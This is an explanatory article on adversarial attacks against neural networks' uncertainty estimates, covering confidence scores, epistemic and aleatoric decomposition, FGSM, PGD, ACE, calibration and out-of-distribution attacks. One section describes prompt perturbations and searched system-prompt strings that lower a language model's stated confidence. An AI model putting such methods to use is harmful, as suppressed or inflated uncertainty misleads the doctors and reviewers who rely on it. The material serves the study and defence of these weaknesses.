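# Adversarial attacks on epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates

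## Confidence scores, epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that causes a wrong output. The best-known attacks target the network's answer. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that no viewer would notice, yet an image classifier labels it a cat. Many networks also output a number that indicates how far users can trust the answer, and an attacker can target that number, with or without changing the answer. A wrong diagnosis can then appear reliable, or a correct one can appear so doubtful that a doctor has to redo the work.

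The simplest uncertainty estimate is the confidence score, the largest probability in a classifier's output. Other estimates separate a model's uncertainty by cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model. Each estimate is a different function of the network's outputs, so an attack that works on one may not affect another.

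### Softmax and the confidence score

A classifier that chooses among $K$ classes computes one real number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{confidence score} = \max_k p_k .$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence score is 0.67.

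A confidence score of 0.67 does not necessarily mean that a prediction will be right two times in three. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a network calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence score of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They compared a small five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. According to a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, later architectures are often better calibrated without any correction, though good calibration on familiar data does not carry over to unfamiliar data.

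A single network with fixed weights computes one function, which gives an output for every input, including inputs far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, point out that if the logits keep growing in some direction, softmax pushes the winning probability towards 1 even where no training example supports the answer. A single softmax score of 0.99 based on extrapolation therefore looks the same as one based on thousands of similar training examples.

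### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with two examples. The best possible model of a fair coin toss can do no better than give heads and tails a probability of one half each, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who knows no Swahili may think "kichwa" equally likely to mean "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it (the word means "head"). Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example from weather forecasting, where a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on so little data that the 20% is itself doubtful.

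The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Risk analysts later used them for two parts of a model's total uncertainty, and machine-learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s.

Aleatoric uncertainty depends on how the model's designer chose to describe the inputs, so the usual textbook distinction between irreducible aleatoric uncertainty and reducible epistemic uncertainty is a little too simple. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for calibrating ensembles, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Some houses with the same price and area sell in that time and others do not,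 so the aleatoric uncertainty is high. Collecting more data on price and area alone cannot reduce it, but adding the location removes much of it.

Epistemic uncertainty also has a wider and a narrower sense. Hüllermeier and Waegeman include doubt about whether the designer picked the right type of model. In practice, as *Machine Learning* (2025) observes, the term usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. Most of the estimators below measure only this narrower kind. If several networks share the same mistaken assumption, their predictions will agree and the epistemic estimate will be low.

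The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when a system can decline to answer or collect more data, because collecting data helps reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction may not matter if the system always has to answer, an argument that Hüllermeier and Waegeman note Bayesians often make.

### Getting several predictions for one input

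Most methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by making several predictions for the same input, each with a different plausible set of parameters, and measuring how much the predictions differ. A procedure called an estimator turns these predictions into a single uncertainty number.

Bayesian neural networks are the most principled source of such predictions. Instead of fixing the weights $w$, the designer starts from a prior distribution over them, and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, which gives more weight to parameters that fit the data. The answer for an input $x$ is an average over all plausible parameters, the posterior predictive distribution:

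$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, which commonly doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples that approach the true posterior, but they are so slow that researchers mainly use them to check faster approximations.

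MC dropout is one of those approximations that need less computation. Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step, so that no unit depends too much on another. Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on after training, run the same input through the network $T$ times and compare the outputs. They argue that this amounts to sampling from an approximate posterior, and it works on any network that already uses dropout. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and gave it twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images classified as 5, the softmax output could be as high as 1, but the outputs varied so widely over 100 runs that Gal and Ghahramani thought it unreasonable to return an answer.

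Deep ensembles do not rely on the Bayesian argument. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starts and average their probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg rank this method as the reference standard for quality. They explain that networks with different starts reach distinct solutions, whereas dropout runs are variations on a single solution and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. Most variational Bayesian networks share this weakness. An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train and run, which is one reason researchers are interested in single-pass estimators based on Dirichlet distributions or on distances to the training data.

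### Splitting the entropy

Bayesian sampling, MC dropout and ensembles all deliver the same raw material: $M$ probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input, with an average $\bar p$. The usual way to turn them into uncertainty numbers goes through entropy,

$$H[p] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

which is 0 bits if one class has probability 1, 1 bit for a fair coin, and at most $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

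$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, interpret $I$ as the amount one would expect to learn about the parameters from the true label of this input. $I$ is near zero if the training data have already settled the parameters that matter for the input. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) derived a decomposition of this kind for Bayesian neural networks with latent variables and used it to choose which data to collect. The decomposition has since become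 standard for classification, although researchers dispute whether it separates the two kinds of uncertainty soundly.

A small calculation shows what the split can detect. Take an ensemble of four networks and a problem with two classes.

| Outputs of the four networks | Averaged softmax | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
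| Two give (1, 0), two give (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two give (0.9, 0.1), two give (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When all four networks give (0.5, 0.5), each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. When two networks are certain of one class and two are certain of the other, each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the full 1 bit of total uncertainty is epistemic. Heiss and colleagues compare the undecided networks to several doctors who all find a case too unclear to diagnose, and the divided networks to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. The difference would matter to a patient, but the averaged softmax doesn't show it because it is (0.5, 0.5) in every row of the table. An attacker who turned contradictory networks into undecided ones would therefore remove the epistemic uncertainty without changing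 the confidence score of 0.5 or the total uncertainty of 1 bit.

The decomposition also limits the attacker, because entropy is never negative and so the mutual information can never exceed the total. Smith and Gal point out that low total uncertainty therefore guarantees low mutual information. An attack that pushes the averaged prediction close to certainty in any class, right or wrong, must also push the epistemic estimate down. High total uncertainty can occur with either high or low mutual information. For example, a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 gives high total uncertainty but little mutual information, because every sampled network divides its probability between the two digits in the same way.

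Predictive variance is the other common epistemic measure. For classification it is the spread of the single predictions around their average, taken over all classes:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_{mk}-\bar p_k\right)^2 .$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 0, 0.25 and 0.16 for the three rows of the table, which puts them in the same order as the mutual information. Smith and Gal explain this by showing that replacing the logarithm in the mutual information with the first term of its series leaves $\sigma^2$ times a constant. The approximation is loose, giving 0.72 bits where the true value is 1 and 0.46 where it is 0.53, but it often ranks inputs well enough.

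In regression, where the output is a number such as a distance, variance does the whole job. Each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Papers use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" differently. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) treats the variance of the predictions as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the average prediction as aleatoric, as is common in image segmentation, although that entropy is the total uncertainty in the decomposition above. Two papers' attacks on "epistemic uncertainty" may therefore optimise different quantities.

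### Adversarial perturbations

An attacker who could change an input without limit could swap one photograph for another. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm in which to measure it. Under the most common choice, the max norm, the attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image network's label for a photograph with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

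Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one step. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

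Such tiny changes have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum can shift by about $1{,}050m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

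Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors. The perturbation budget was large, at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Although the attack targeted only the label, the confidence scores did not indicate the errors.

FGSM is quick, and its designers did not intend it to find the best perturbation within the budget, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. The same work writes the step in a targeted form, with a minus sign and the loss for a class of the attacker's choosing, so that the input moves towards that class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on FGSM by taking many small steps of size $\alpha$:

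$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can change direction, unlike FGSM. Attackers usually start at a random point within the budget and repeat the run from several such points.

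In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is about the classification loss, and the experiment doesn't show that attacks on an uncertainty estimate would reach similarly consistent values. PGD remains the standard test for defences (*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025).

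Both methods need gradients, which require access to the network's weights. An attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on a substitute network, and it often transfers to the target network. $L$ can be the classification loss or any other quantity with a usable gradient, such as entropy, mutual information or variance.

### What an attacker could harm

Attacks on uncertainty estimates cause harm through the decisions that depend on those estimates. In selective prediction, a system answers when its uncertainty is below some threshold and refers the other inputs elsewhere, often to a person. Gal and Ghahramani imagined a post office that sorts letters by machine and hands the illegible ones to staff. Guo and colleagues said that disease-diagnosis networks should hand over to doctors when confidence is low. An attacker who lowers the uncertainty gets the system to give a wrong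 answer instead of referring the input. An attacker who raises it sends everything to the reviewers, and Ledda and colleagues describe a clinician overwhelmed by tumour scans that did not need a second look.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the same numbers to catch kinds of input absent from the training data, since epistemic uncertainty should be high for them. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a system that counts people in crowds from surveillance video. In extreme weather or bad light, its counts may be far too low, and high uncertainty would lead the police officers monitoring it to disregard them. If an attacker suppresses that uncertainty, the officers will trust a count that understates the size of a dangerous crowd.

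Some defences use uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. Smith and Gal examined the idea that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, in regions where the training data barely constrain the model, and so should have high mutual information. This defence assumes that the attacker has not manipulated the uncertainty estimate.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Unlike a predicted label, an uncertainty estimate for an image has no true value to be checked against. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call this the main difficulty in evaluating uncertainty estimates. Researchers therefore check whether the estimates are useful over many inputs, commonly using three measures.

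Expected calibration error (ECE) tests the confidence score. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_J$ by confidence score, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\big| .$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This result depends on the number of bins, and because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

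AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty estimate separates two groups, such as out-of-distribution (OOD) and familiar inputs, or wrong and right answers. It equals the probability that a random member of the group that should have higher uncertainty scores higher than a random member of the other group. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the estimate tends to be higher for the group that should have lower uncertainty.

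An accuracy–rejection curve tests selective prediction directly. It plots accuracy on the remaining inputs as a growing fraction of the most uncertain ones is rejected. The risk–coverage curve, which Gillis and Trappenberg use, shows the same information as error rate against the share of inputs answered. If two of ten predictions are wrong and those two are the most uncertain, rejecting 20% of the inputs raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. If an attacker makes those two the least uncertain, the same rejection removes two correct answers and accuracy falls to 75%. The AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones drops from 1 to 0.

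Each measure is insensitive to some changes that an attack can exploit. ECE depends only on the confidence score and the label, so it stays the same when mutual information changes but the averaged softmax does not. AUROC and the accuracy–rejection curve depend only on how the inputs are ranked by uncertainty. If an attack halved every uncertainty value in a test set, both would stay the same, but a deployed system with a fixed threshold would accept inputs it used to reject.

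## Attacks on the confidence score and what they leave out

An attacker can make a classifier's confidence scores useless without changing any of its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a lender that grants loans only where its model is most confident of repayment. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender could perturb the applications so that the model is most confident about the people who will default. An ordinary adversarial attack would lower the model's accuracy, which the lender might notice, but this one only reorders the confidence scores.

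### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) lowers a network's confidence on inputs it classifies correctly and raises it on inputs it gets wrong. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tank with high confidence and, with low confidence, mistakes a pair of binoculars for a tank. After the attack, both labels are unchanged, but the classifier is more confident about the binoculars.

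Let $\kappa(x)$ be the confidence in the predicted label for input $x$. A perfect attack would produce perturbed inputs $\tilde x_1, \tilde x_2, \dots$ such that, for every pair,

$$\kappa(\tilde x_1) \le \kappa(\tilde x_2) \iff P(\text{error on } \tilde x_1) \le P(\text{error on } \tilde x_2),$$

so that more confidence always means a higher chance of error. ACE approximates this with one step of the same form as FGSM:

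$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the network is right,}\\ x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the network is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the step changes the label, ACE halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times, then returns the original input. The attack doesn't have to push an input across a class boundary, so it can work with smaller perturbations than an attack on the label. Its main weakness is that the attacker must know the true label to choose the direction. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a second accurate model could supply the labels. An attacker who only wants every "approve" to look safe would not need the true labels.

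ACE was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the harder setting, the attacker could get only labels from the target network and computed the gradients on a group of substitute networks. The damage is measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate on the answered images, averaged over every share of images the system might answer.

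| Target and its confidence measure | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50, confidence score | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, averaged softmax | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
| One MobileNetV2, confidence score | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2 with MC dropout, entropy | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

The attack leaves the single ResNet50's accuracy unchanged at 76%. Random confidence scores would give an average error rate of 24%, and ranking every wrong answer above every right one would give about 58%. The attacked ranking gives 45.7%, which is much worse than random. An attacker with access to the weights needs a smaller perturbation. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, an EfficientNet classifier was wrong on almost all of the 20% of images about which it was most confident.

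Galil and El-Yaniv also report that the ResNet50's average error rate doubled to 14.2% at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$. Pixel values in these experiments run from 0 to 1, so one step in an 8-bit image file is about 0.004. Saving the image would erase a change this small, so the result applies only to an attacker who can alter the values just before they enter the network.

Ensembles and MC dropout reduced the damage but did not prevent it, and larger ensembles held up better than smaller ones. Both attacked measures came from the averaged prediction. The ensemble used the largest averaged probability, and MC dropout used the entropy of the average, which is the total uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv did not measure how much the individual networks or dropout runs disagreed. They suggest that a future attack on regression could raise the variance of an ensemble's outputs on accurate predictions and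 lower it on inaccurate ones, which is the closest they come to an epistemic estimate.

### Four attacks on calibration

ACE damages the ranking of the answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attack*, instead set out to make the confidence scores themselves as wrong as possible, again with the predicted label fixed. They define two basic attacks. If $k$ is the predicted class and $p_j(\tilde x)$ is the probability of class $j$ for the perturbed input, the attacker minimises

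$$M_{\text{under}} = p_k(\tilde x) - \max_{j \ne k} p_j(\tilde x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k(\tilde x),$$

and rejects any change that would make another class the winner. The under-confidence attack narrows the gap between the top two classes. The over-confidence attack pushes the winning probability towards 1.

The other two attacks combine the under-confidence and over-confidence attacks. A maximum miscalibration attack applies the under-confidence attack to every correct answer and the over-confidence attack to every wrong one, so like ACE it requires the true labels. A random confidence attack draws a target score for each input and moves the confidence up or down to reach it. These scores look more natural than scores clustered at one or two values, but they carry no information.

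The ECE that a maximum miscalibration attack can cause has a simple upper bound. Suppose a classifier with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$. The lowest possible confidence score is $1/K$, when all classes are equally likely. In the worst case, the correct answers all have this score, so their accuracy is 1 and their confidence $1/K$. The wrong answers all have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the inputs gives

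$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q)\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

Obadinma and colleagues ran the attacks on two kinds of image network and three datasets, using 500 test images from each dataset. Their main version uses Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that improve the loss. Square Attack needs the output probabilities but not the weights. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The network's accuracy was 0.881 throughout.

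| Attack | ECE | Average confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Over-confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Under-confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 |

For this network the bound is $1 - 0.881/100$, or about 0.99, well above the 0.606 that the attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limit of 1,000 search steps. The loss function probably contributes too. $M_{\text{under}}$ falls to zero when two classes tie, which can happen at a confidence score of 0.5, and the search stops when the gap between them is below 0.01. The loss therefore doesn't push the score further down towards $1/K$, which is 0.01 here.

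The over-confidence attack seems weak in the table because ECE can stay low even when a network is always fully confident. If such a network is right 88% of the time, its ECE is only about 0.12. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the attack raised the ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.936 to 0.992, and the ECE fell slightly, from 0.035 to 0.028. The attack improved the network by that measure, but it also made wrong answers harder to catch with a confidence threshold.

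Lowering confidence is usually easier than raising it by the same amount. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images with a confidence score near 0.9 and counted the queries an attacker needed to shift a ResNet-50's score by about 0.1. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. For a vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The shape of the softmax function probably explains part of the difference, since going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the log odds by 0.8, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes them by 2.4. The pattern reversed in attacks on the whole ResNet-50 test set, where the over-confidence attack used fewer queries on average (16 against 74) because most images already had confidence scores close to 1.

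These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks on the label. A detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the network's internal features separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean CIFAR-100 images perfectly (AUROC 1), but its AUROC for maximum miscalibration images was 0.72.

### Defences against calibration attacks

Most of the defences that Obadinma and colleagues tested did little against the maximum miscalibration attack. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one constant, improved the ResNet-50's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images to 0.034, but under attack the ECE was 0.643, worse than with no correction. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, reduced the ECE under attack to 0.431 but lowered accuracy by nine points. Training on calibration attacks instead of ordinary ones lowered accuracy less, but only reduced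 the ECE under attack to 0.504. Three networks from a public leaderboard of robust models had an ECE between 0.21 and 0.25 under attack, but their ECE was already between 0.14 and 0.19 on clean images, and their accuracy was at most 0.69.

Two methods that adjust only the outputs did best on the ResNet-50. The first, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, slightly alters the logits to send a query-based search in the wrong direction. Its ECE under attack was 0.225, but it may not protect against an attacker who has the weights and so does not depend on such a search. The second, compression scaling, is the paper's own proposal and reached 0.218. It compresses all confidence scores into the top few of 15 bins. If it uses the top three bins, for example, no score can be below 0.8.

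Compression scaling works partly because it caps the ECE that any attack can cause. If correct answers cannot score below 0.8, the worst possible ECE for a network with an accuracy of 0.881 drops from 0.99 to about 0.30. The mapping also preserves the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that the attack has raised above a right one stays above it, and selective prediction does not improve even though ECE falls.

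Obadinma and colleagues evaluate all of this through the confidence score, using ECE and a second calibration measure that does not use bins. In their conclusion, they call for better recalibration and better defences but mention no other measure of uncertainty. Later work on calibration has kept this focus on the confidence score. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that attacks can significantly harm calibration, and they propose guaranteed limits on the harm.

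### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

ACE and the calibration attacks start from inputs that belong to one of the network's classes. An OOD input has no correct class, so the system should reject it. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, perturb such inputs until the network accepts them. They take the class $\hat y$ that the network already favours and solve

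$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x + \delta), \hat y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f(x+\delta)$ is the network's output and $L$ is a loss such as the one used in training. This is a targeted form of PGD. It needs no true label, which removes the main practical obstacle to ACE.

Zeng and colleagues trained one set of models on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. They trained another set on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographed house numbers. The models rejected any input with a confidence score below 0.9. The tests covered deep ensembles and three methods that estimate uncertainty with a single network. DUQ measures the distance from an input to the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training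 data. The table gives the share of OOD inputs that each method rejected.

| Method | Letters, clean | Letters, attacked | House numbers, clean | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| DUQ | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| DUE | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| SNGP | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

No method was reliable on both pairs of datasets. DUE rejected almost none of the attacked letters but most of the attacked house numbers, and SNGP failed badly on both.

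The ensemble figures should be read with some caution, because Zeng and colleagues used a single-step attack on the ensembles and a ten-step attack on the other models. When they raised the budget for the house numbers from 0.016 to 0.063, the ordinary ensemble rejected more of the attacked images than of the clean ones (0.76 against 0.53). They suggest that the best budget differs between datasets. Another possibility is that one large step overshoots the region where the ensemble is confident, in which case a ten-step attack might have done more damage.

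The attack works through the output probabilities for every method, including DUQ, whose distances Zeng and colleagues convert into probabilities before computing the entropy and the rejection rate. The results therefore show that a rule based on confidence fails, but not how a separate epistemic estimate would have responded.

### Stated confidence in language models

A language model can state its confidence in words, for example by adding "80%" to an answer. Users and attackers can both obtain this number without access to the model's internal probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for changes to a prompt that lower the stated number. Some of their attacks replace words with synonyms or insert typing errors. Others use an evolutionary search to find a string of words that lowers confidence across many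 questions when added to the system prompt.

The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30% and often also changed the answers. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse. The effect depended heavily on how the user asked the model for its confidence. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, synonym swaps barely changed GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence when it gave a plain answer (94.7 to 94.4), but lowered it from 69.5 to 62.4 when the model rated each step of its reasoning. The main experiments used this model and Llama-3-8B, both now old, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for current systems.

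Like the image attacks, these attacks target a single score, but they need not keep the answer the same. One of the tested prompting methods samples several answers to the same question, which could be compared with each other. Obadinma and Zhu instead take the most common answer and average the stated confidences, and the attack lowers that average. They do not attack a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

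### What a confidence attack misses

The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence score, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits. An attack on the confidence score alone does not distinguish between them. The under-confidence loss of Obadinma and colleagues rewards a smaller gap between the top two classes, which is 0 for the first output and 0.25 for the second. A perturbation that moved the network from the second output to the first would therefore count as progress for the attacker, although it would lower the entropy by half a bit.

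With more classes the entropy can vary much more. If the confidence score is $c \ge 0.5$ and there are $K$ classes, the entropy $H$ must lie in the range

$$h(c) \;\le\; H \;\le\; h(c) + (1-c)\log_2 (K-1),$$

where $h(c) = -c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$. The minimum occurs when one other class has all the remaining probability, and the maximum when the other classes share it equally. For 100 classes and a confidence score of 0.5, the entropy can be anywhere from 1 to 4.3 bits. For a score of 0.99, the range is only 0.08 to 0.15 bits.

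An over-confidence attack that brings the averaged prediction close to certainty also forces mutual information close to zero. The effect of an under-confidence attack on mutual information is not guaranteed, because any entropy it adds may be aleatoric, epistemic or a mixture.

A single softmax output contains no information about disagreement between models, and an ensemble's averaged output can have a high confidence score even when its members disagree. Suppose ten networks choose between two classes and the system accepts any input with a confidence score of at least 0.9, the threshold that Zeng and colleagues used. If all ten networks give (0.9, 0.1), the total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, all of it aleatoric. If nine networks are certain of the first class and one is certain of the second, the average and the total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The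 system accepts both inputs. A check on mutual information could reject the second, and an attacker who had optimised only the confidence score would not have prepared for that check.

An experiment by Obadinma and colleagues illustrates this ambiguity. They built an under-confidence attack on a vision transformer and applied it to an ensemble of that transformer and a ResNet-50. The ensemble's average confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.920 to 0.708. Confidence may have fallen in both networks, or it may have fallen in the transformer while staying fairly high in the ResNet-50. Either outcome is compatible with the average, but the second would raise the epistemic estimate more.

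Galil and El-Yaniv attacked MC dropout with access to the weights, comparing a direct attack on the entropy of the averaged dropout runs with an indirect attack on the confidence score of one run without dropout. The direct attack did slightly more harm at very small budgets, but the indirect one did much more at larger budgets. They suspect that the confidence score gives the attacker better information about an input's distance from the boundary between classes. The comparison does not show that the indirect attack is enough in general, because both attacks took a single step, so the direct one may have been poorly optimised, and the test recorded only total uncertainty. To change the mutual information while keeping total uncertainty fixed, an attacker has to include the predictions of the individual dropout runs in the objective.

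## What it means to attack an uncertainty estimate

An attack on an uncertainty estimate uses the same methods as an attack on a label, with a different quantity in the objective. Let $U(x)$ be the number that an estimator returns for an input $x$, such as the total uncertainty, the mutual information or the predictive variance. Ledda and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

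The attacker searches within the perturbation budget for the lowest uncertainty when $\gamma = 1$, which is an over-confidence attack, and for the highest when $\gamma = -1$, which is an under-confidence attack. Neither the true label nor the network's answer appears in the optimization problem, so the attack may change the answer or leave it as it was, whether right or wrong.

### Integrity and availability

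Security researchers distinguish attacks on integrity, which make a system accept something it should reject, from attacks on availability, which stop people from using the system normally. Ledda and colleagues classify over-confidence attacks as attacks on integrity and under-confidence attacks as attacks on availability.

Suppose a program outlines tumours on medical scans, and a doctor takes a second look whenever its uncertainty is high. If the program misses part of a tumour and an attacker lowers the uncertainty, the doctor accepts the incomplete outline. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example of the opposite attack, in which a system uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's clinical data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty for every patient makes the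 hospital run unnecessary further analyses.

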